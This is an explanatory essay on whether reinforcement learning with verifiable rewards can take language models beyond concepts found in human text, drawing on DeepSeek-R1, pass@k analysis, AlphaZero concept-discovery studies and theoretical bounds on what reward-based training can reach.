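# Does superhuman reinforcement learning in language models require concepts absent from human text?

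## What the question means: reinforcement learning, superhuman performance and concepts

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights so that its predictions come close to what people wrote in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more probable. Models trained this way have outperformed most human contestants in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about what it would take for them to surpass all humans. The models may only need to use ideas already present in human writing more reliably and in new combinations, or they may need to form concepts that no human has written down.

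### From human text to a base model

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful example because the company has described its training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the data is only approximately "human text". The data included a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of reasoning worked out in writing.

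The pretraining objective measures only how closely a model's predictions match text that people wrote, not whether that text is correct or skillful. Because the text contains mistakes, a base model asked the same question many times will sometimes produce a correct solution and sometimes a typical student's error.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a numerical result, a unit test or a formal proof. Guo and colleagues applied it directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One update went as follows:

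1. The system drew 32 questions and sampled 16 complete attempts at each from the current model. A complete attempt, reasoning and answer together, is a rollout.
2. A program checked every rollout. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one; for code it ran the program against test cases. (Rollouts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)
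3. The system compared each rollout with the others on the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct rollout scores about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38.
4. The procedure then adjusted the weights so that the tokens of the rollouts with positive scores became more probable and those of the others less probable, within limits on how far one update could move the model.

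DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

The reward in this loop depends only on the final answer, not on whether the reasoning resembles a human's. Guo and colleagues deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit the model. A rollout that reached the right number by steps no mathematician would recognise would earn the same reward as a textbook solution, so nothing built into RLVR discourages unfamiliar ways of thinking if they work better.

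But the model learns only from its own attempts. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the average and the update for that question is zero. *VERPO* (2026) makes this explicit for a simpler version of the rule that skips the division. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 will contain no correct rollout and so produce no update. At a success rate of one in a million, practically every group will produce none. An idea has to turn up in some rollout by chance before the procedure can make it more common. Each update also changes which ideas are likely to turn up in the next batch, and much of the dispute is about how far this shift can go.

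A model can train for months without a person judging any of its answers and still draw every idea it uses from the books and web pages it was first trained on. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use "beyond human supervision" to mean that fewer parts of the learning process need continued human work. They state that the phrase does not measure how much human knowledge the system contains.

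### Counting attempts: pass@k

To tell whether training has added an ability or only made an old one more dependable, researchers need to know what the base model could do with many tries. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%. Its pass@256 is about 99.4%, because the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.98 to the power 256, or about 0.6%.

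Now suppose that RLVR raises the success rate on this problem from 2% to 90%. This is a large practical gain, but pass@256 barely changes. Such a gain is usually called sharpening, meaning that correct answers the base model could already produce become more frequent and no new ones appear. Expansion would mean that the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts.

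Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed how far apart the two ends of the curve can lie. Their model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure also shows how unevenly difficulty was spread. Had every problem had a 28.8% success rate, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them, so on roughly three problems in ten the true rate must have been very low or zero. Chen and colleagues also warn against measuring a success rate and putting it into the formula above, which gives biased results. They draw n samples, more than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible batches of k that would include at least one success:

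$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In mathematics, the measure counts a problem as solved even if the model reached the right number through wrong reasoning, and such lucky guesses become more likely with more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution to any problem. Saying that the base model could have produced a solution is therefore empty without stating the number of attempts.

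### Beating people without a new idea

"Superhuman" can also mean several things. DeepSeek-R1-Zero beat the average contestant, which is a low bar for this purpose. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, by which a model transcends its sources when its expected score is higher than that of the best single person whose data it learned from. Beating every living expert is stricter still. None of these standards refers to concepts, and a model can meet all of them by ordinary means.

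A model trained only to imitate people can make fewer mistakes than they do. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of online chess games by players rated up to 1000, with no reward and no statement of the rules, and it played at about 1500. The improvement came from lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At low temperature, the model almost always plays the move that its sources collectively make most often, which amounts to a majority vote. Since weak players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of their blunders, and most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when sources contribute equally, sampling without lowering the temperature can never beat the best source, because the result is the average of them all. The method depends on disagreement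 among the players, and a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated experts was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest, yet a model trained on their combined writing answered more than 80% of queries correctly. Real people, however, often share misconceptions, and a majority vote can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes.

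A language model can also have broader knowledge than any single person. It can be equally knowledgeable about cryptography, international law and the novels of Dostoevsky, provided that specialists in each field write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts from different sources. Abreu and colleagues set up cases in which one source contains the fact that leads from A to B and another contains the fact that leads from B to C. A model that has learned both facts can get from A to C, though neither source is enough on its own.

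Search, which means trying many possibilities and selecting the ones that work, can also improve performance. Codex gained 41 percentage points from a hundred tries and a set of unit tests, with no change to the model. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that early chess engines won by searching on top of human chess knowledge. Speed is closely related, since a faster worker can search more before the deadline. It is also a considerable advantage by itself in timed contests, and some part of any model's standing in timed programming contests must come from it.

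None of these four advantages adds a new idea. A Roman clerk who never slipped, had mastered the accounts of every trade, tried every method and worked a thousand times faster than his colleagues would be superhuman, but he would still calculate in numerals that have no zero. Positional notation with a zero turned long multiplication into a short routine that children can carry out, and it made whole classes of calculation easier for everybody, including slow clerks. A new abstraction like this changes the number of steps between a problem and its solution. Abreu and colleagues call this case skill discovery and leave it outside their taxonomy.

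In practice, a single impressive result rarely shows whether a model relied on a good abstraction or on extensive search, because enough search can produce the same result on any one problem.

### What "absent from human text" can mean

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task and that one agent can pass on to another. People who ask whether a model needs concepts from outside human text can mean three different things, so they often misunderstand each other.

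The mildest is a new combination of known human concepts. The wheeled suitcase is an everyday example, since people had both suitcases and wheels long before they put them together. The A-to-C answers in the experiment above are very small combinations of this sort. A proof that applies a standard tool from one field of mathematics to a problem in another would be a large one.

A new teachable concept is an abstraction that is absent from human writing but that people can learn once they are shown it. Zero was one before anyone wrote about it. Much of the history of mathematics consists of such additions, so a model that produced one would be doing something people have done before, perhaps faster.

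An unteachable concept is one that is useful to a system but that people cannot learn even when they are shown it. Suppose that a chess program computes a single quantity from thousands of faint regularities in a position, none of which matters much alone, and that this quantity reliably predicts the winner. A grandmaster could read the formula, study a thousand labelled positions and still be unable to judge the next one.

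There is no sharp line between new concepts and old ones. Zero can be described in older words, as a sign for an empty column, and in that sense every new concept is a combination of old ones. A reasonable test is whether the concept gets reused as a single unit in many problems, without anyone breaking it down first. It is also hard to tell whether a concept is "unteachable", since a failed lesson may only show that the lesson was bad. Text also records only part of human knowledge. Experienced carpenters and chess players rely on plenty that nobody has ever written down, so a concept missing from the training data may still be familiar to someone.

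### New outputs and new representations

A concept can be new in a model's output, such as a move, program or proof, or in the computation that produces it. Novelty in one is poor evidence of novelty in the other. To study the computation, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity in the network, often directions in its activations, that represent some property of the input.

Superhuman performance and a departure from human concepts can each occur without the other. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess without seeing a human game, plays at a superhuman level, but *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different chess network, one of grandmaster strength.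 Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. This shows that human concepts become harder to find in the deeper layers, but not that better concepts replace them, because a network can also contain patterns that have no human name and no particular use.

### Two answers

One answer is no, on the view that RLVR mostly sharpens what the model learned in pretraining, and that human ideas are enough to exceed human performance when they are recombined and applied with fewer mistakes and more search. The other answer is yes, on the grounds that human ways of thinking limit performance, and a model that optimises hard enough against a reliable check will have to abandon them.

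People who give the first answer usually cite Yue and colleagues, who found that the base models could already produce the reasoning of their trained models. People who give the second cite Guo and colleagues, who argue that copying human thought "prevents the exploration of superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Neither group quite makes the claim that others draw from its work. Yue and colleagues' finding is about paths of reasoning, not concepts. Guo and colleagues argue for letting models explore non-human pathways, which does not imply that success requires them. They also credit pretraining with supplying the plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning selects.

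Benchmark scores, published proofs and activation patterns bear on different parts of this disagreement, so each kind of evidence has to be considered separately. Games are the natural place to start because a program can learn to play them without human examples, and people can then study what it learned.

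## What AlphaZero learned that human players had not

DeepMind designed AlphaZero to learn chess, shogi and Go from their rules, without human games. Researchers can therefore check which human ideas it discovered independently and whether it found any that strong players lacked. Its training differs from RLVR in several ways that affect how far the findings apply to language models.

### How AlphaZero learns

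AlphaZero combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network computes a probability for every possible move and a value, which estimates the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search uses the network to look ahead. In the version that Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, it ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one path through the possible continuations. According to Silver and colleagues (2018), it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there. The search usually visits the strongest moves most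 often.

Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search. Suppose the network gives a bishop move a probability of 5%, but simulations that try it keep reaching good positions, so the move ends with 60% of the visits. Training raises the network's probability for that move towards 60%. It also moves the value estimate towards the actual result of the game, which the rules decide. The next search starts from a better first guess and wastes fewer simulations on bad moves, so it can find plans that earlier searches could not, and its results give the network better training targets.

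AlphaZero trains without anyone supplying good moves. Its network starts with random weights and gives all moves roughly equal probability. To keep the games varied, McGrath and colleagues added random noise to the network's probabilities and chose the first thirty half-moves of each game at random, weighted by how often the search had visited each move. RLVR depends on useful ideas turning up by chance, whereas AlphaZero's search routinely tries moves that the network rates as unlikely. This is practical because a chess position typically has only a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

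### An opponent of the right strength

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network during training and played them against each other to see how quickly it improved. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000. The 64,000-step copy won 79 games against the 32,000-step copy, drew 20 and lost one.

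If the 16,000-step copy had trained only against the 32,000-step copy, it would have lost every game, and the results could not have separated its good moves from its bad ones. RLVR has the same problem when all the rollouts in a group fail. An opponent that moved at random would have been just as useless, because the copy would have won every game. Self-play avoids both problems because the players are evenly matched, so small improvements lead to wins. Over the million training steps, McGrath and colleagues replaced the game-generating network every 1,000 steps, so the opposition improved along with the player from the first random games to superhuman play.

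Mathematics has no built-in opponent that improves with the model. A fixed set of problems does not get harder, so someone has to find new ones.

### Go programs with and without human games

DeepMind's Go programs can be compared by whether their training began with human games. Silver and colleagues (2016) trained the first AlphaGo on games by human experts and then through self-play, and it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Two later versions, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, also began with human games. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and AlphaGo Master beat the world number one, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, began with random play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) chart the programs' Elo ratings. A 400-point lead on this scale means an expected score of about 91%.

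| Program | Starting point | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random play | Over 5,000 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis attribute its strength to a method that "is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The score is weak evidence for that explanation, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different design, with one network instead of two and no hand-made input features. AlphaGo Master was rated about 1,100 points above AlphaGo Lee, although both began with human games, and AlphaGo Zero was rated a few hundred points above Master. Human games were unnecessary, and the ratings suggest that they may have held the programs back a little, but they did not keep Master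 at a human level.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, reports that a network trained to imitate human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. At best, AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's move in about half of positions.

This doesn't mean that professionals err on every other move, because a position can have several good moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess four times, changing only the random starting point, and compared the networks' replies to a famous opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%. The other two gave almost as much to a different reply, and many players consider both replies equally good. Since copies of AlphaZero can favor different moves this strongly, a difference between AlphaZero's move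 and a person's is poor evidence that AlphaZero has a superior concept.

The most famous surprise in computer Go is move 37 of AlphaGo Lee's second game against Lee Sedol, which neither Lee nor the commentators had expected. Like a reasoning model, AlphaGo Lee was trained first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning, so a human starting point evidently doesn't confine a system to moves that people would consider. But AlphaGo Lee also searched before every move, so the move alone doesn't show whether its network contained a new idea or its search had found an exception to the old ones. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, suggests that Go players can perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, in pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it. Move 37 therefore doesn't yet meet the test of a concept that people can reuse as a single unit.

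### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

To find out what AlphaZero's chess network had learned, McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "has a bishop pair" gives 1 or 0, and "mobility" gives a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these rules from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with human chess knowledge programmed into it, and added 116 of their own.

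McGrath and colleagues then tested each concept with a linear probe. For each of up to 100,000 positions from human games, they recorded the 16,384 activations *z* at one layer of the network. They fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* to bring *w·z + b* as close as possible to the concept's value, with a penalty that limited how many activations the probe could use. (For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the sum into a probability.) They then scored the probe on positions that had not been used to fit it. The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the placement of the pieces even if the network had not. As controls, they ran the same test on the raw board and on an untrained network. For many concepts the controls gave low scores, so the trained network must have been computing something relevant.

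Probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. By the tenth of its twenty main layers, one probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

AlphaZero also learned the concepts in a recognisable order. McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts best predicted the network's value estimate during training. Material (roughly, who has the more valuable pieces) and space began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only around step 32,000, when the probe scores for many concepts also rose sharply. Standard opening moves became dominant between steps 25,000 and 60,000, and by step 128,000 the relative values of the pieces were close to those in textbooks. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former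 world champion and a co-author, saw a similar order in the games. He judged that the 16,000-step copy evaluated material only crudely, and that the 64,000-step copy stood out for its handling of king safety.

These results suggest that strong optimisation need not drive out human concepts. AlphaZero was never rewarded for resembling people, yet after a million training steps it had learned piece values and king safety. Such concepts are apparently useful summaries of how chess works, as well as customs that players pass on.

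A good probe score shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent. Probes failed to recover some concepts involving pawns, possibly because the number of activations was limited.

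The later layers are harder to explain. Most probe scores stopped rising by about the tenth layer, and some then fell. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material became harder to predict from the later layers, which fits earlier analysis suggesting that AlphaZero weighs material differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a similar gap in its deeper layers. The unexplained activity might be routine work, such as choosing between moves, or might include ideas that have no human name.

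### Looking for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in the later layers. They began with positions in which the final AlphaZero network and an earlier, already very strong copy chose different moves. These differences reflected what AlphaZero had learned late in training. The final version was 75 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the earlier one.

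For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that a plan based on the concept makes activity in that direction stronger than it would be in the rejected line. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen and rejected lines, the task is to find a vector *v* that solves

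$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two scores. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would separate the lines, giving the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, and the second activation would be a candidate for the concept behind the plan. Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, and reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

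Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Their preprint reports that the inequalities held in 90% to 92% of new cases for strategic themes such as knight outposts, but in only 73% to 77% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a theme's vector could also make the network better at puzzles on that theme. At least some of these vectors therefore influence the choice of move, which a probe alone cannot establish.

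Many of the candidate vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the team applied two filters. One tested whether another network could learn the concept. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. The team trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gains depended on which positions were used. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

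The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves were no more varied. The team then took *k* of the directions from each set, $u_i^{H}$ for the human games and $u_i^{A}$ for AlphaZero's, and measured how well each set could reconstruct a candidate vector:

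$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{H}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{A}\Big\|^2.$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every value of *k* the team tried, and 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

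A vector that counts as "novel" here is untypical of recorded grandmaster play, but some player may still have thought of the idea. The human directions came from positions that grandmasters actually reached, so a plan they knew about but avoided would look new. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

### Teaching four grandmasters

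Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the surviving concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first spent about two hours on puzzles, with four for each of three or four concepts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same positions, then two more hours on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments contained no faulty reasoning.

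All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after the lesson. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the others from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 25% before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, though without an immediate win. The grandmaster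 called the bishop move "clever", and found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before the lesson and in two of the four new ones afterwards.

Every part of that plan has a name in ordinary chess. Players already provoke pawn weaknesses and sacrifice queens, although they usually give up a queen for an immediate gain. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, and this example looks like a new combination of that kind. The case for a new teachable concept rests on the grandmaster's later success with unfamiliar positions selected using the same vector. Two puzzles are weak evidence for that, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the positions have in common.

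### How much the experiment can support

The improvement is uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3. Scores changed on ten concepts and rose on eight of them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, eight or more would rise about one time in eighteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who already search for non-obvious ideas.

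Some of the grandmasters' "failures" on the puzzles reflected a difference in aims. In one endgame, AlphaZero made a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called it "definitely a wrong move" in practice, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero trains against an equal, so nothing in its training favors a difficult draw over an easy one. In another puzzle, a grandmaster avoided a queen move because of the attack it seemed to allow. AlphaZero's search had found a tactical answer to that attack, which shows better calculation but may not involve any new idea.

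The method looks for one direction per plan, so it can also miss ideas that the network stores in a more complicated form and plans that depend on several ideas at once. The teachability filter discards anything that an older copy of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the study provides limited evidence about unteachable concepts. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, but this figure doesn't estimate how common unteachable concepts are, because the rejects also included familiar ideas and vectors that fitted a single position. The candidates that passed were also the ones most likely to be teachable to humans.

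Even among these concepts, Kim reports, there were some that no grandmaster learned. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, then missed the corresponding move after the lesson. The lesson was an hour with the computer's lines and no explanation, so the miss might not mean the concept is unteachable. According to Kim, coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing.

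## What theory says reinforcement learning can reach from a pretrained model

RLVR has no counterpart to AlphaZero's search, so what a language model can learn depends heavily on which ideas pretraining has made likely to appear in its rollouts. Theorists have calculated what a model would learn from rewards under ideal conditions and how much sampling it would need, and have found that the sampling requirement is the tighter limit.

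### Where training would end

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the base model. For a single question, let $q(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing the output $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $R(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the base model rarely writes. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

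To find the best possible π, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum, but its β corresponds to 1/β here.

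With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weight of every correct output grows by the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalisation, and the weight of every wrong one stays the same. If the base model succeeds with probability *c*, the odds of success therefore become

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{correct})}{\pi^*(\text{wrong})}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

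| Base model's success rate | Success rate at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10¹² | About 2 in 100 million (2×10⁻⁸) |

Shifting all of the model's probability to correct answers incurs a penalty of β ln(1/*c*) and raises the reward by at most 1. When correct answers are very rare, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward.

The penalty can hold a model close to its base, but this barrier depends strongly on β. At β = 0.03, the multiplier is about 3×10¹⁴, and a success rate of one in 10¹² becomes 99.7%. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with all its wrong answers removed, and any success rate above zero approaches 100%. RLVR doesn't need a penalty, and many training recipes have none, including DAPO, an open-source recipe that Wu and colleagues use in several comparisons.

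The optimum also preserves the relative probabilities that the base model assigns to correct answers. If the base model writes a textbook proof a thousand times as often as an unfamiliar one, the optimal model does too, because both proofs earn the same reward and their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. A pass/fail reward therefore gives unfamiliar ideas no advantage on problems that familiar ones solve. If every familiar approach to a problem fails, training would shift probability only to an unfamiliar one that succeeds.

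### Finding a first success

The formula describes where training would end, but the model can get there only by sampling correct answers. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability

$$1-0.9999^{16}\approx 0.0016,$$

or about 0.16%. In the other 99.84% of groups, the reward produces no update. In the version of the method that Yang and colleagues describe, the penalty still applies to such groups. An unbroken run of failures then only pulls the model back towards its reference model.

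When only one of 16 sampled answers is correct, it has a large effect, scoring about +3.9 after normalisation, against −0.26 for each of the 15 failures. But a correct answer has to be sampled first, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million rollouts in total. If its success rate had stayed at 1 in 10,000 on every question, it would have produced around 530 correct answers. At 1 in 10¹², the expected number is 0.000005. The optimum for a small β has a success rate near 100% in both cases, but training would have correct answers to reinforce only in the first.

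In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many answer checks reinforcement learning needs in a simplified language model. Each answer has *N* tokens, the model chooses each token from *k* options, and exactly one sequence is correct. If the base model gives the correct sequence probability α, reinforcement learning can train it to answer reliably after a number of checks that grows roughly as 1/α. A model that chooses every token uniformly at random has α = $k^{-N}$, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only final-answer rewards can avoid needing this many checks.

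They illustrated the result with artificial questions whose answers had 128 tokens, each chosen from 32 options. On four of the 32 types of question, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 updates, each on 1,024 new samples, the success rate on those four was still practically zero. The success rate rose when the model received a reward after every correct token, because the model could then find the answer one token at a time. Trying each option at each position takes at most 4,096 checks, whereas there are more than 10¹⁹² complete sequences.

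Such step-by-step rewards require a judge that can tell whether an unfinished answer is likely to lead to a correct one. For an unsolved problem, such a judge may not exist. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion.

The simplified model also makes the task harder than it often is in practice, since a real theorem usually has many correct proofs and a language model needs to find only one. More importantly for the question of concepts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu keep the network's features fixed and train only its last layer. Their model cannot form a new internal representation under any reward, so their theorem covers how hard it is to find an answer but not whether reinforcement learning can produce new features.

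### The support theorem

A stronger claim is that RLVR cannot take a model outside the support of its base model, which is the set of outputs the base model gives nonzero probability. *On the Limits of RLVR*, a 2025 conference abstract, presents this as a proven limit on discovering new solutions. The version of *The Invisible Leash* before its October 2026 revision contains such a theorem. It assumes that training starts from the base model and learns only from outputs that the current model samples. An output with zero probability is then never sampled, so it never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero.

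The theorem is correct but rules out almost nothing. A language model converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. Because *e* to any power is positive, every token has some probability, and so does every string of tokens. The base model's support therefore contains every proof short enough for it to write, including proofs that use concepts no human has thought of. A token's probability is exactly zero only when sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, for example, sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens when they tested two models on mathematics problems.

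Wu and colleagues therefore gave a second version of the theorem for effective support, which leaves out any output whose probability is below a small threshold ε. They argued that such an output won't appear among the sampled successes, so its probability can change only when training makes wrong answers less likely. This frees some probability, and tokens that were already likely receive most of it. They calculated that over *K* updates with step size η, the probability of an output *T* tokens long can grow by a factor of at most

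$$e^{2\eta TK}.$$

They concluded that the output remains negligible, since a finite multiple of a vanishingly small number is still vanishingly small. But in practice the number of samples determines ε, so it is not vanishingly small, and the factor can be enormous. With a step size of one in a million, 10,000 tokens and 10,000 updates, the factor is $e^{200}$, or about 10⁸⁷, which makes the bound too loose to rule out much. The argument also applies to one question in isolation, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every question, so a success on one can raise the probability of an answer to another.

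The October 2026 revision makes a narrower claim. It proves that ideal reweighting doesn't change which answers have nonzero probability, or how likely the correct answers are relative to one another, but it says reweighting can make rare correct answers likely enough to sample in practice. It also corrects an earlier theorem that RLVR always makes a model's outputs less varied. If a question has one wrong answer with probability 90% and one correct answer with probability 10%, moving both to 50% makes the output more varied.

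### What models gained and lost in training

*The Invisible Leash* also reports measurements, which are stronger evidence than its theorem. Wu and colleagues tested models on the same questions before and after RLVR, allowing hundreds or thousands of attempts per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Model after RLVR | Attempts per question | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
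|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 (maths), 2,048 (other) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 (maths), 1,024 (other) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
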